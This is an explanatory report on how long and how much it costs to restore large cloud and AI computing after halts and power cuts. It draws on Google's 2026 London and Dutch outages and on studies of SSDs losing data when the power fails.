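# The cost and time of restoring large-scale computing after an abrupt shutdown

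## What has to come back after a shutdown

Large computing services run in data centres, which are buildings full of servers with their own power and cooling equipment. The biggest, called hyperscale, can link hundreds of thousands of machines. Companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out much of this capacity as cloud computing, and banks, shops, hospitals and ministries run their systems on it. A growing share of the capacity is used to train and run AI models. An operator can stop almost any of these systems within seconds or minutes, but restarting them takes longer because most layers of equipment and software cannot start until the layers below them work.

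Cloud companies also divide their capacity into regions and zones. A region is a provider's group of data centres in one area, which share networks and management services. A zone is a part of a region with its own power and cooling, so a failure there should leave the rest of the region running. Google Cloud aims for 99.9% availability in a single zone, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. When a customer spreads the same work over several zones, it aims for 99.99%, which allows about 4 minutes. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses "region" differently, to mean a set of neighbouring buildings that share both network and power connections, so a single electrical fault could in principle stop the whole region.

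### From the grid to the customer

Electricity comes in from the grid at high voltage, and transformers step it down in stages before it reaches the servers. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS), usually a bank of batteries, sits between the grid and the servers. It carries the load while diesel generators start, which typically takes 10 to 15 seconds. At a London facility that lost power in October 2026, the batteries could last only about five minutes, according to Google Cloud (2026).

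The backup equipment is a common point of failure. The Uptime Institute certifies data centres and surveys their operators every year. In its *Annual outage analysis 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) asked operators for the usual root causes of their major power-related outages. UPS failure was the most common answer (39%), ahead of failures of the switches that transfer load from the grid (34%) and of the generators (28%).

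Some AI sites leave most of this layer out. Microsoft chose a location near Atlanta with a dependable grid supply and installed no on-site generators or UPS for the GPUs, the specialised chips that train AI models. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says this provides 99.99% availability for the price of 99.9% and makes the site faster to build. The site has some energy storage, but Microsoft says it is for smoothing fluctuations in demand. If the grid failed, the GPUs would probably lose power before anything could be saved.

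Cooling has to come back next, before the servers can run. Nearly all the electricity a server draws becomes heat, and a hall can overheat within minutes if the chillers and pumps stop. The chillers and pumps also need power, enough to add 40% or more to the load on the generators.

Once power and cooling are back, the network has to return, because servers that cannot reach one another can do very little. Storage comes next, because in a large cloud customers' data is often stored on separate machines from the ones that do the computing. A program that starts before its data is readable will fail or, worse, overwrite data.

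The control plane is the layer above storage, made up of the services that create, place, start and stop workloads. *Control planes and data planes*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, distinguishes it from the data plane, which does the actual work, such as running a workload or answering a disk read. To launch one virtual machine (a rented computer that exists in software on a shared physical one), the control plane must find a physical host with room, allocate network interfaces, prepare a storage volume, issue credentials and apply security rules. Control planes are more complicated than data planes and so, according to AWS, statistically more likely to fail. A virtual machine that is already running may survive such a failure without anyone noticing, but a stopped one needs the control plane to start again. After a full shutdown, every virtual machine in the building needs it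 at once.

The control plane also depends on other services. Google Cloud's *Geography and regions* explains that all of Google's cloud services rely on a few internal tools for networking, access to data centres and checking identity. Engineers and programs cannot make repairs until they can prove their identity. Meta's engineers found that such services can also come to depend on one another in a circle, so that none can start first.

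Customers' own programs come back last. Google's reliability guide treats an application as a stack of tiers that is down if any tier is down. It multiplies the tiers' availabilities, so three tiers at 99.9% each give about 99.7%. This calculation assumes that the tiers fail separately and at random. After a shutdown, all the tiers are down at once, and their recovery delays add up. If storage takes two hours to recover and the control plane then needs another hour, customers wait at least three hours, however quickly their own software starts.

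### Three ways of stopping

How much of this stack has to restart depends on how the stop happened.

A software halt stops programs, or blocks access to them, while the machines stay powered. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a system for stopping the company's research models, halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Power, cooling, network, storage and the control plane keep running. The halt can destroy any data the programs held in memory and had not saved. For an AI training run, that means the progress since its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state. This data may survive if the operator pauses the program without ending it.

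In an orderly shutdown, operators have warning before the machines go off. For a single virtual machine, Google Cloud sends a shutdown signal, waits briefly for programs to finish cleanly, and restarts the machine on other hardware. For a whole site, the warning might be a hurricane forecast, and Meta describes its methods as well tried when it has at least a few hours' notice. Data on disk stays consistent and the equipment is unharmed, but the contents of memory are lost, and every layer that went off has to be restarted in order.

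A power cut, accidental or deliberate, stops programs before they can finish and erases the contents of memory at once. Some data may be left half-written, a condition known as an unclean shutdown, and engineers then have to check and repair the storage before anyone can use it. Some equipment may also fail permanently. If the cut covers a whole region, the control plane also goes down and the operator faces a cold start, in which none of the site's own services is running to help start the others. To limit data loss, Meta puts batteries in its server racks and sends a warning, called the Power Loss Siren, so that software can write the contents of memory to disk before the power runs out.

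Real incidents often combine abrupt and orderly shutdowns. In July 2026 the grid voltage dipped for three milliseconds at a Dutch data centre that houses part of a Google zone. The backup supply on one side failed to take over, and one row of servers lost power completely. The pumps that circulate chilled water stopped and did not restart, and the second cooling source was out of use because of construction work. Network switches triggered alerts for temperatures above 60°C within 41 minutes, and the hall reached 44°C after about two hours (Google Cloud, 2026). Engineers began switching machines off half an hour later. Three and a half hours after the dip they had shut down everything they could still reach, but the heat had already tripped all six clusters of one storage service and knocked out four storage nodes of another. Despite two hours of warning, only some of the equipment was shut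 down in an orderly way. Google is now working on a way to trigger such shutdowns automatically.

### Restoration time and total outage time

Total outage time runs from when a service fails until it is back to normal. Restoration time is only the last part of that period, starting when power returns or the halt is lifted.

Suppose a data centre loses power at 09:00, gets it back at 10:00 and is serving customers normally at 15:00. The total outage is six hours and the restoration time is five. Now suppose the operator of another data centre halts its software at 09:00 on a Monday to investigate a fault, lifts the halt at 09:00 on Thursday and has everything normal by 11:00. The total outage is 74 hours and the restoration time is two. Total outage makes the deliberate halt look about twelve times as bad as the blackout because it includes the 72 hours for which the operator chose to keep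 the software stopped, but restoration took less than half as long.

Whoever orders a halt can choose how long it lasts and end it early. Restoring the systems afterward takes additional time, which may be much the same whether the halt lasted a minute or a day.

The Dutch incident shows how lopsided the split can be. Google gives the total as 14 hours and 55 minutes. Cooling was back after the first 4 hours and 26 minutes, which leaves about ten and a half hours of restoration, or 70% of the outage. (Google's detailed log has the last customer servers healthy more than an hour later still.) The services did not come back together:

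| Service | What it provides | Time from return of cooling to full recovery |
|---|---|---|
| NetApp Volumes | File storage | 2 h 50 min |
| VMware Engine | Private clouds of virtual machines | 5 h 31 min |
| Bare Metal Solution | Whole physical servers, mostly for databases | 10 h 29 min, or 11 h 37 min by the detailed log |

Recovery of the private clouds closely followed the order of the layers. Engineers began on the network 51 minutes after cooling returned. They then had to wait for a technician to arrive and restore the console servers, which staff use to reach equipment when the ordinary network is down. The network was fully restored about three and a half hours after cooling returned, and the customers' machines took two more hours. For the bare-metal service, seven hours passed between the first and last reboots of customers' servers, although only nine customers were affected.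 Google's list of fixes for that service includes making staff more available during major events, which suggests that staffing affected the speed of recovery as much as the equipment did.

The end point of a recovery also needs to be chosen carefully, because services can return to normal in stages. After an outage in Google's Oregon region in August 2026, errors on some services fell to zero immediately, but those services ran slowly while they worked through the backlog of requests. Creating new virtual machines in one zone took even longer to return to normal, because the software had to clear old locks and reconcile its records (Google Cloud, 2026). A recovery time based on errors would therefore be shorter than one based on when queued jobs finished.

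### What a halt costs, and who pays

Different parties bear the costs, which do not all grow with the same factor. The right-hand column below is a judgement about the usual case.

| Cost | Who bears it first | What makes it larger |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged equipment | The owner of the building or of the machines | An abrupt stop; heat |
| Lost or suspect data | The customer who owns the data | An abrupt stop |
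| Repeated computation | Whoever was running the job | An abrupt stop; an old checkpoint |
| Idle equipment | The owner, or a tenant on a fixed lease | Every hour until work resumes |
| Lost sales and service credits | The provider | Total outage time |
| Harm to customers | Customers and the people who rely on them | Total outage time |
| Staff time | Provider, building operator and customers | A long or disorderly restart |
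| Checks before restart | The operator in labour, everyone else in waiting | An abrupt stop; doubt about what went wrong |

The parties involved are often separate companies. A third-party provider ran the Dutch building and was responsible for repairing the broken backup unit. Google had to restore its own services and then asked customers to verify that their virtual machines worked. Two power panels also had to be checked by hand before electricity could be restored to the affected row.

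Service credits are refunds that a provider owes when availability falls below the level promised in the contract. The Dutch outage lasted about twenty times the monthly downtime that Google's general target allows for a single zone, though the affected services have their own contracts. Providers normally deduct the credit from the customer's bill, so it bears little relation to how much business the customer lost. This may be one reason 18% of the organisations in the Uptime Institute's 2026 survey now insure themselves against cloud outages.

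When an AI training run stops, few outside customers are affected, so most of the loss falls on the developer, as repeated computation and expensive chips standing idle. Donnellan and colleagues expect that lost work alone could make major power or cooling failures at training sites expensive. They also note that operators built some large training sites quickly, using relatively fragile designs borrowed from cryptocurrency mining, although more recent sites seem sturdier.

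Reducing some of these losses can increase others. When Meta prepared for sudden power loss, it decided that it could tolerate brief service errors and a limited number of failed racks, but not lost data, permanent damage to its buildings or lasting effects beyond one region. A company with those priorities will accept a slower restart if the extra hours protect the data.

Figures for the total cost of an outage don't separate restoration from other losses. In the Uptime Institute's 2025 survey, 57% of operators put the cost of their most recent major outage above $100,000, and one in five put it above $1 million. Only 94 operators answered, and the question covered all costs "from outage to full recovery", including damage to reputation. Donnellan and colleagues attribute rising costs mainly to the number of businesses that now depend on a single site, which makes each hour of downtime more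 expensive. But they also observe that even a brief loss of power can lead to a long recovery while systems restart, data resynchronises and staff replace broken parts.

Most of the cost of a halt could come from stopping, from the time spent stopped, or from restarting. If it comes from stopping, a few minutes' warning and a clean shutdown would remove most of it. If it comes from the time spent stopped, a short halt costs little, and whoever ordered it can limit the cost by ending it. If it comes from restarting, a one-minute false alarm could cost nearly as much as a justified halt of several hours, and the people with the authority to order a halt would have a reason to hesitate.

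## A London cloud zone loses power, October 2026

On the morning of 20 October 2026, one of the three zones in Google's London region lost all power for 80 minutes. Most customers' virtual machines took nearly five more hours to come back. The cut was accidental, but a deliberate one would have affected the machines in much the same way. Google Cloud (2026) published a timeline detailed enough to separate the time without power from the time spent restarting.

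### Why the generators never started

The building normally takes electricity from the grid through two feeds, A and B, which give every critical system two separate supplies. Staff can also manually switch the site to a standby grid connection. If the grid fails, a pair of industrial controllers should start the diesel generators before the batteries run out.

A routine generator test on 14 October found problems, and engineers opened the circuit breaker on feed B to make repairs, leaving feed A to supply the whole building. At 06:53 British time on 20 October, an underground cable outside the site failed, cutting off feed A. Feed B was still live up to its open breaker, and the controllers' voltage sensors were on the grid side of that breaker. The sensors therefore detected a normal supply even though no power was reaching the building, and the controllers never signalled the generators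 to start. The backup controller also failed to start them because it ran the same logic and read the same sensors. Duplicate equipment can still fail together if both copies share their control logic, as Neiss (2026) points out in *Google Cloud: Steuerungsfehler legte Cloud-Zone lahm*.

Staff on site tried to transfer the load through the controllers, which blocked the command because of the same live reading on feed B. They then began switching to the standby connection, but the batteries ran out before the switch was complete.

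The power failed at 07:00, about seven minutes after the cable fault. In principle, that is enough time for an orderly shutdown of at least the storage machines, which is the purpose of Meta's rack batteries and warning signal. Google describes no such attempt in London. Its monitoring systems alerted the cloud engineers at 07:04, when the servers were already off, so staff at the building seem to have known about the fault well before the engineers did.

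### Eighty minutes off, almost five hours to restore

Power from the standby connection reached the site at 07:54, and the data halls had electricity again by 08:20. The restoration ran as follows:

| British time | Event | Time since the halls regained power |
|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | Batteries run out; servers, storage and network equipment go off | |
| 08:20 | Data halls have power | 0 |
| 08:40 | Management software starts rescheduling jobs | 20 min |
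| 08:45 | Network devices are back | 25 min |
| 08:50 | Storage devices begin to recover | 30 min |
| 11:13 | Enough storage is ready to prepare for traffic | 2 h 53 min |
| 11:45 | Engineers begin to readmit traffic | 3 h 25 min |
| 12:01 to 12:29 | Engineers bring virtual machines and their disks back | 3 h 41 min to 4 h 9 min |
| 12:46 | Customers can create new virtual machines again | 4 h 26 min |
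| 13:08 | 99.5% of virtual machines are healthy | 4 h 48 min |
| About 19:00 | The last managed databases recover | 10 h 40 min |

Google counts the main outage as ending at 13:08, after 6 hours and 8 minutes. By that count, the power was out for 80 minutes and restoration took the other 288, or 78% of the outage. Restoration's share was about 70% in the Dutch incident of July 2026, but the cause there was mostly heat, and Google Cloud was restoring different services.

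The ratio depends on when restoration is counted as complete. Restoration took just under four hours if it ended at 12:11, when Google's services and programming interfaces were available again but some virtual machines were still missing, and more than ten and a half hours if it ended when the last database was restored.

Using 3.6 as a multiplier for other outages would also be a mistake. The storage was damaged when the batteries ran out, and the devices would have needed much the same repair if power had returned after five minutes. A shorter cut would have left a smaller backlog, so some later steps might have gone faster, but a ten-minute cut at this site would probably still have caused an outage of several hours.

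Storage recovery began half an hour into the 288 minutes, when the network was already back. Making enough storage usable took the next 143 minutes, almost exactly half the total. Engineers then spent 32 minutes on checks and preparation. Readmitting traffic and bringing back the virtual machines took the last 83 minutes.

While storage was recovering, staff reset and tested the controllers that had failed to start the generators, and Google says it had also verified the backup power by 11:13. Waiting for both storage and backup power made sense, because another power cut during the repairs could have undone much of the work. But storage probably determined the length of the wait, since Google attributes it to the large number of storage devices, some of which were still recovering after 11:13.

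### What an unclean shutdown leaves behind

Google says little about the repair, only that devices with unclean shutdowns had to recover. But most large storage systems work on similar principles, which explain why recovery is slow.

A storage system rarely writes a change straight to its final place on disk, because that would be too slow. It usually holds the change in memory first, then adds it to a log, which lists changes in order, and updates the main copy of the data later. A power cut can interrupt this process at any point. Changes that were only in memory are lost. Changes in the log survive, although the last entry may be incomplete. The main copy may be half updated, for example with a file's new contents in place but not the index entry that shows where to find them.

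When power returns, the system reads the log from the last point when the data was known to be consistent. It repeats each complete change and discards any incomplete one at the end. It can also compare blocks of data with their checksums, short codes calculated from the contents, to find blocks that are part old and part new. Until this is finished, a program that opens the data may read something that was never true, such as a payment that has left one account without reaching another.

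Cloud storage keeps several copies of the same data on different machines. Normally, if one machine fails, the others keep running and bring it up to date when it returns. But a disk that belongs to a single zone usually has all its copies in that zone, so a power cut like the one in London stops every copy at once, each at a slightly different point, which adds work to the recovery.

Suppose three machines hold copies of one disk, and the system confirms a change to the customer once two of them have recorded it. After the power cut, the first machine has every change up to number 1,003, the second up to 1,002, and the third up to 1,001. Two machines hold change 1,002, so the customer may have received confirmation of it, and the system has to keep it and copy it to the third machine. Only one machine holds change 1,003, so the customer can't have received confirmation of it. The system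 may keep or drop it, provided all three copies end up the same.

Suppose the third machine finishes its repairs first, and a database starts up using only that copy, which lacks change 1,002. If that change was a payment, the database has no record of it and gives the number 1,002 to the next payment. When the other two machines return, there are two different versions of change 1,002 and no safe way to merge them automatically. The system avoids this by waiting until it can read at least two of the three copies, because any two include at least one that has every confirmed change.

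The number of devices also lengthens the wait. A provider may spread one customer's virtual disk over many physical devices, and the disk is fully usable only when all its pieces are. As an illustration that doesn't use London's figures, suppose a disk depends on 100 groups of devices, each with an independent 99% chance of being ready. The whole disk then has only about a 37% chance of being ready. If each group's chance is 99.9%, the disk's rises to about 90%. Most of the hardware can therefore be working while most customers are still waiting, and the length of their wait depends far more on the slowest repairs than on the average one. Some drives may also have developed faults of their own, which adds to the delay.

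### Holding services back

The management software began rescheduling jobs at 08:40, ten minutes before the storage devices started to recover. Such software is designed to assign work to machines when they reappear, but many of the rescheduled jobs would have started before their data was ready.

Google says its responders "chose not to restore services that would otherwise make this worse," and that some customers' virtual machines stayed off longer because of steps responders took to prevent data loss. It doesn't say what the danger was. The most likely risks are that programs would have written to disks still under repair or started from an out-of-date copy. They would also have competed with the repair for the same drives and network links. Many systems automatically try to replace a missing copy of data by making a new one elsewhere. That works well when one machine fails, but it can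 create an enormous amount of extra traffic when thousands of copies are missing at once.

So the responders accepted a longer outage to lower the risk of permanent loss, the same priority Meta chose in its planning. Google hasn't estimated how much sooner customers could have returned without this caution. The decision seems to have worked, since Google states that its data-processing service, Dataflow, recovered with no data loss and reports no lost data for the other services.

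After checking system health and storage integrity, engineers began letting traffic back into the zone in controlled steps at 11:45. By the end, six hours' worth of postponed jobs and repeated requests were waiting, and admitting them all at once could have brought the zone down again, a problem known as restart overload. Engineers also gave existing work priority over new work. *Google Cloud outage in London hits Revolut, Lloyds and DPD* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Google told customers at 12:58 that they might not yet be able to create new workloads, though Google later said that creation of new virtual machines had resumed at 12:46.

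### The slow tail

The virtual machines were healthy again by 13:08, but many of the services built on them took longer to recover. Google Kubernetes Engine, which runs customers' programs in clusters of machines, fully recovered at 14:37. AlloyDB, a managed database, was more than 99% recovered by 14:16, and its last affected instances came back at 16:28. A few databases on another service, Cloud SQL, took until about 19:00.

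Several of these delays happened because the automatic repair tools could deal with one failed machine but not with the many failures that a power cut produces together. For example, in Apigee Edge, which manages the interfaces through which programs exchange data, clusters with one machine in the failed zone recovered by themselves when power returned. Engineers had to restore clusters with two or more machines there by hand, because the automatic replacement system couldn't handle several losses at once. Some of the replacement machines then timed out while trying to reach outside software repositories and started with an old version of the program, which delayed the recovery further.

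Customers could use some databases in Memorystore, which keeps frequently used data in memory, normally, but the control plane still had them marked as under repair, and customers could not resize or export them. Engineers took up to 24 hours to correct all the mismatches manually. By most measures of an outage, these databases would count as recovered on the morning of 20 October because they were answering requests.

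Staffing probably limited the pace of recovery, as in the Dutch incident, because a zone-wide power cut leaves engineers with many separate problems to fix by hand.

### The two zones that kept their power

Google expects machines confined to a single zone to go down when that zone fails, but its regional services should survive the loss of one zone without the customer doing anything. Some did, including Dataflow, which began sending new batch jobs to other zones within about a minute, and the Bigtable database, which switched to healthy copies wherever customers had set it up to do so. Other services also had problems in the two zones that still had electricity.

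The first difficulty was a shortage of capacity in the other two zones. If three equal zones share the work evenly, losing one increases the load on each of the others by half, and they can absorb it only if they were running at two-thirds of capacity or less. Google hasn't published how full the London zones were. From 07:09, automatic systems and customers' own programs moved work into the two surviving zones, which soon had no free capacity in some services. Queues built up and requests failed. Some customers who had prepared to restart their machines in another zone found no room there. Google gave priority to customers who had reserved capacity.

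The control plane caused a separate set of failures. Some of the services that manage the whole region kept sending requests to components in the failed zone. Each request waited until it timed out, which delayed work unrelated to the failed machines. Engineers eventually changed the routing so that the regional services stopped sending requests to the failed zone.

Some automatic switches to backup copies also stalled. A Regional Persistent Disk keeps a second copy of its data in another zone, so that a database can continue there if the first zone fails. Google says the London zone failed in an unusual sequence, and it is looking for extra signals that would let the disk service recognise such a case. Databases whose disks failed to switch could not switch either. Most of the affected Cloud SQL databases recovered by 09:00. Notifications of the failure reached AlloyDB late, and some of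 its databases waited up to 95 minutes for their automatic switch to begin. If that wait is counted from the start of AlloyDB's problems at 07:07, the slowest switch began at about 08:40, after power had returned to the failed zone. About 4% of the databases then got stuck and needed manual repair.

A configuration mistake defeated the protection in some clusters of one service, Apigee X. The service is meant to keep three copies of its data, one in each zone, and can work as long as two of them agree. In the affected clusters, two of the three copies were in the zone that lost power. Those clusters returned errors until engineers rebuilt the missing copies in nearby zones. The service as a whole had elevated errors for 7 hours and 19 minutes, longer than the main outage.

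A service could also partly recover and then get worse. About 45% of the instances of Looker, a data-analysis product, stopped responding when the power failed. Engineers restarted its messaging system and reduced the figure to about 15% within two hours. Problems in the Kubernetes control plane then raised it again to around 35%, and it then stayed near 20% for several hours. Looker had lost services it depended on, and its engineers could do little to make the recovery last until those services were stable.

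An operator who deliberately cuts power to one zone should therefore expect disruption in neighbouring zones too. With a planned cut, the operator could at least move work out and redirect the control plane first, and wait until the other zones had spare capacity.

### Banks and other users

Customers of the affected companies saw the effects early, but Google was slow to provide information. It posted the first notice on its public status page at 09:35, more than two and a half hours after the batteries ran out, and offered no workaround. An update at 10:24 suggested moving work to another zone or region if possible. Google first mentioned a power failure at 12:12. Until then, companies had little information to help them decide whether to wait or move their systems, and moving late in the morning would have helped little.

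Revolut, a digital bank, reported the most serious problems. Ingham writes that they affected card payments, transfers, cash withdrawals, sign-ins and its trading platform, although Revolut said customers' money and data were safe. Revolut's status page for Singapore also listed 27 services as only partly available, according to EconoTimes' *A Power Event Affected 38 Products in Google Cloud's London Region* (2026). That page gave no cause, but Reuters cited a person familiar with the matter who linked Revolut's problems to Google.

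Revolut's app and cards were still partly degraded at 17:00, nearly four hours after Google's main recovery, according to *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage* (Neely, 2026). Neely, an adviser on technology governance, drew on press reports and a newsletter, so the time is second-hand. The delay would fit the usual order of recovery, in which cloud customers' own systems come back last.

The evidence for other users is weaker. ABC News' *Google Cloud outage hits UK banks* (2026) lists Lloyds, Halifax and HSBC among the banks that reported disruption. Lloyds and HSBC confirmed that some customers were having difficulties, but EconoTimes notes that neither bank blamed Google. A Reuters story published by KSL, *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks*, quotes Royal Mail as saying that letters and parcels were unaffected. The courts service had trouble with its video system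 for remote hearings, though it was unclear whether Google was the cause. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, includes hospitals among those affected. The Reuters story supports this only with reports collected by Downdetector, which relies partly on user complaints. NHS England had not responded to Reuters' questions.

None of these accounts gives the cost of the outage, but a survey by the software company New Relic allows a very rough estimate. Haranas reports that the survey put the average cost of a high-impact outage at $1.85 million an hour for the affected business. At that rate, a company that was down for the whole of the main outage would have lost about $11 million, some $2.5 million during the 80 minutes without power and nearly $9 million during the restoration. The average comes from other outages, and a bank that loses card payments in the morning may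 have much higher or lower costs. But the proportion lost in each period depends only on the timeline if the hourly rate is constant.

Companies that prepare for outages also bear part of the cost. Monzo, another British digital bank, has built a separate backup bank, according to Neely. Regulators may now push other companies toward similar backups. Since July 2026, Britain's financial authorities have directly overseen Google Cloud and three other cloud providers, because a failure at one of them could disrupt many firms at once. The Financial Conduct Authority contacted Google and the affected firms on the day of the outage.

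### What Google promised to change

Google's most specific promises concern the electrical fault. It corrected the controllers by 26 October and tested the generators under the building's full load. It also rewrote the emergency procedure so that staff can start the generators or change the supply by hand before the batteries run out, and on-site teams now practise this twice every shift. Google planned to check sites with similar controllers by 15 November and to add a second round of code reviews for new buildings by 18 December.

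The building took longer to return to normal than any of the services. In its report of 27 October, Google expected the grid company to repair the cable by the end of the month. A week later, Google had revised that estimate to 13 November and planned to put the site back on its two main feeds on 17 November, four weeks after the failure. Until then, the site was to stay on the standby connection.

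Google Cloud is less definite about the speed of recovery. Its virtual machine and disk teams are working on ways for clusters to recover from an unplanned power loss "more quickly and safely". They will also extend their regular disaster tests to cover the loss of power to a full cluster, from the cut to the return of customers' machines. Neiss recommends that customers also regularly rehearse a complete restart of their storage and the services that depend on it.

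The database teams have promised faster switching to backup copies, and the Apigee X team will require the three copies of each customer's data to be kept in three different zones. Google is also building a system that automatically notifies customers when a whole location fails. Its published fixes for London don't include using the minutes of battery power for an orderly shutdown, although it is developing automatic shutdowns in response to the Dutch cooling failure. Google has set no target for how quickly a zone should recover from a power cut and gives no completion dates for the work on faster recovery.

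## Hardware and data that do not survive a power cut

Some power cuts have permanently destroyed customers' data and broken some of the machines that held it. Most of this damage happens in storage, because a drive that loses power during a write can corrupt data it had already saved. Other parts survive the cut but fail when someone switches them back on. Google reported hours of repair but no data loss after the London power cut.

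### How a drive loses data

A hard disk records data as magnetic patterns on spinning platters. If the power fails while the disk is writing a sector, the smallest block it can write, the sector may end up with a mix of new and old data. Its error-correcting code then no longer matches its contents, and the disk reports the sector as unreadable. The rest of the data is usually safe, because the platters keep spinning long enough to generate the power needed to move the heads away from the data.

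A power cut can do more harm to data on a solid-state drive (SSD) than on a hard disk, even though an SSD has no moving parts. SSDs store data as electric charge in flash memory cells. To write to a cell, the drive adds charge in steps, checking the level after each one, and a power cut can leave the cell between two valid levels. Most SSDs keep two or more bits in each cell, and those bits often belong to different pieces of data, so an interrupted write can corrupt data that the drive finished saving long before.

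An SSD also depends on an internal map of where each piece of data is. It needs the map because it cannot overwrite flash in place, so it writes each change to an empty area and erases the old copy later. Saving the whole map after every write would be too slow, so the drive holds recent changes to it in ordinary memory, which a power cut erases. If the drive can't rebuild the map, the data may still be in the flash cells, but the drive has no record of where. Better drives carry a supercapacitor, which stores enough energy to copy that memory into flash after the power fails. Supercapacitors add to the price, and manufacturers try to keep them small.

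### Tests that cut the power deliberately

The best-known experiments are in *Understanding the Robustness of SSDs under Power Fault* (2013). Zheng, Tucek and colleagues tested 15 SSDs from five manufacturers, priced from $0.63 to $6.50 a gigabyte. They built a circuit that cut power to the drive while the computer running the test stayed on. They sent the command to cut the power over a separate connection, so neither the operating system nor the drive could shut down cleanly.

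In each round, the test software filled the drive with known records. Several programs then wrote new records to random places for a set time, such as 30 seconds, and the circuit cut the power at a random moment. Each record contained a checksum, a timestamp and its intended location, so when the power returned, the software could detect whether a record was corrupt, in the wrong place, or missing even though a later one had survived.

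After more than 3,000 cuts, 13 of the 15 drives had lost data that they should have kept. Some had more than one fault:

| Fault | Drives with it |
|---|---|
| Writes missing or out of order | 8 |
| Random errors inside a record | 3 |
| Records partly new and partly old | 3 |
| A large part of the drive unreachable | 1 |
| Drive completely dead | 1 |

One 256-gigabyte drive lost access to 30.5% of its records after only eight power cuts. The researchers suspected damage to the drive's own internal records, because so many neighbouring cells were unlikely to have broken at once. Another drive stopped responding after 136 cuts, although it still drew about as much power as a working one. Even the two most expensive drives, sold for business use, both left records that mixed old and new data.

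Missing writes are especially serious when they affect the logs that storage systems use to repair themselves after a power cut. A log works only if each entry reaches the drive before the change it describes. If the drive keeps the change but loses the entry, a database can't undo a half-finished transaction and will probably contain wrong data after it recovers. On the worst drives, a single cut caused hundreds of writes to be lost or reordered.

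In *Reliability Analysis of SSDs Under Power Fault*, Zheng, Tucek and colleagues (2016) added two drives to the earlier 15 and found faults in 14 of the 17. But they traced many of the ordering errors to a bug in the version of Linux they had used, and they retested six drives with the bug fixed. One drive now had ordering errors after 4% of power cuts instead of after every cut, and three had none. Two of those three had shown no other fault, so probably fewer than 14 of the drives were defective.

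Five of the drives in the later study had capacitors or similar protection. Three of these were the only SSDs to pass every test. The fourth lost or reordered a couple of writes in a typical power cut, and the fifth produced corrupt and partly updated records. The researchers concluded that the stored energy helps only if the drive's software uses it well.

These tests cut the power almost instantly, while a real power supply runs down gradually. *Investigating Power Outage Effects on Reliability of Solid-State Drives* (Ahmadian, Taheri et al., 2018) reproduced the slower decline with six SSDs of three types. The supply took about 900 milliseconds to drain, and the drive dropped out after about 40 milliseconds. Even so, the drives lost data that they had reported as saved up to about 700 milliseconds earlier. Turning off their internal memory cache did not prevent this. In tests that included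 writing, each cut damaged about two records on average, while a drive that was only reading lost nothing.

This suggests that an operator could avoid much of the damage by stopping all writes a second or two before cutting the power, which would add very little time to an emergency procedure. An idle drive still isn't completely safe, because Zheng and colleagues measured bursts of current after a write had finished, probably from the drive reorganising its data. The drives in these studies date from about 2009 to 2015, and most had no protective capacitors, so the failure rates don't apply to drives in a modern cloud.

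### What operators have lost in real outages

Large clouds have lost far less data than these experiments might suggest. On 13 August 2015, four lightning strikes on the local grid briefly cut power to storage systems at a Google data centre in Belgium. According to Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine Persistent Disk issue in europe-west1-b* (2015), about 5% of the zone's standard disks had at least one failed read or write over the next four days. The disks that Google could not fully recover made up less than 0.000001% of the allocated space, or under 10 megabytes in every petabyte. SSD-backed disks had no errors.

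According to Data Center Knowledge's *Lightning in Belgium Disrupts Google Cloud Services*, the servers had their own batteries, but some of the storage hardware was vulnerable to long or repeated battery drain. Google was already replacing that hardware. In almost all cases, the recent data had reached permanent storage, but engineers had to bring the systems back by hand. By the second afternoon, fewer than 0.05% of the zone's disks had read errors. The last few took until 17 August, so a power loss that Google describes as brief led to four days of work.

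Amazon lost equipment and data in Virginia in 2019. The Register's *AWS celebrates Labor Day weekend by roasting customer data in US-East-1 BBQ* (2019) reproduces Amazon's notices to customers. One of the ten data centres in a zone lost its grid supply at 04:33 Pacific time. The generators started immediately but began to fail at about 06:00, and 7.5% of the zone's virtual machines went down. Power was back at 07:45, but 0.5% were still impaired at 12:30.

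If Amazon's last figure, 99.5%, is a share of the whole zone, like the other percentages in its notices, about one affected machine in 15 was still down. The Register takes it to mean that 99.5% of the affected machines had recovered. Some of the remaining machines were only slow to return. Others were on hardware that the power loss had damaged, and Amazon eventually declared some storage volumes unrecoverable without saying how many. One customer lost more than a terabyte and restored it from a copy made about eight hours earlier.

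The worst documented data loss here was at Texas Tech University's High Performance Computing Center, which lost power on 3 January 2016 and again two days later, while staff were still repairing the file systems. Repair software rewrites the records of where files are, so interrupting it can do more harm than the original power cut. The center told users of "major losses" in the shared areas where researchers kept working data, although their home directories were safe (HPCC, 2016). By 11 January, staff had recovered about a third of the affected file systems, some procedures were taking days, and nobody could log in. Staff later recovered many more files by hand, but some important data was permanently lost.

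### Parts that fail when the power returns

A server that has run for years can fail the next time it starts, even if the power cut did no direct damage. The capacitors in its power supply gradually dry out, and a worn supply may have enough capacity left to keep running but too little to start. Similarly, a weak motor in an old hard disk can keep the platters turning but may not be able to move them from a standstill.

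Restoring power also strains the building's electrical system. The capacitors in thousands of power supplies are empty after a cut, and they recharge within milliseconds, drawing many times the normal current. Power supplies contain parts that limit this inrush current, but a breaker can still trip if too many start together. Hard disks then draw extra power for several seconds, because starting the platters takes more power than keeping them spinning. Operators therefore switch racks on in groups, which lengthens the restart.

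Even moving equipment from one power supply to another can overload a circuit. In the Dutch data centre in July 2026, two rows of servers switched to another supply when their feed failed, but an overload breaker cut off the third. Google Cloud attributed this to a load mismatch on that row, which it was still investigating.

Temperature changes do slower damage. Chips, solder and circuit boards expand by different amounts as they warm, so every cycle of cooling and reheating strains the joints between them. The number of cycles a solder joint can survive falls roughly with the square of the temperature change, so doubling the change cuts the joint's life to about a quarter. Sound joints last for many cycles, so a single shutdown mostly breaks joints that were already close to failure.

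In February 2010, about a quarter of the machines in one of Google's data centres lost power. Miller (2010), in *When The Power Goes Out at Google*, writes that power returned within half an hour, but a key group of servers failed to restart properly and the App Engine service was down for more than two hours. Google also blamed outdated instructions and a lack of training, so faulty hardware explains only part of the delay.

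Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States has released much broader failure records. USENIX's *The LANL data* describes them as covering 22 systems with 4,750 nodes, or separate computers, from 1996 to 2005. They include every failure that took down a node and needed an administrator's attention.

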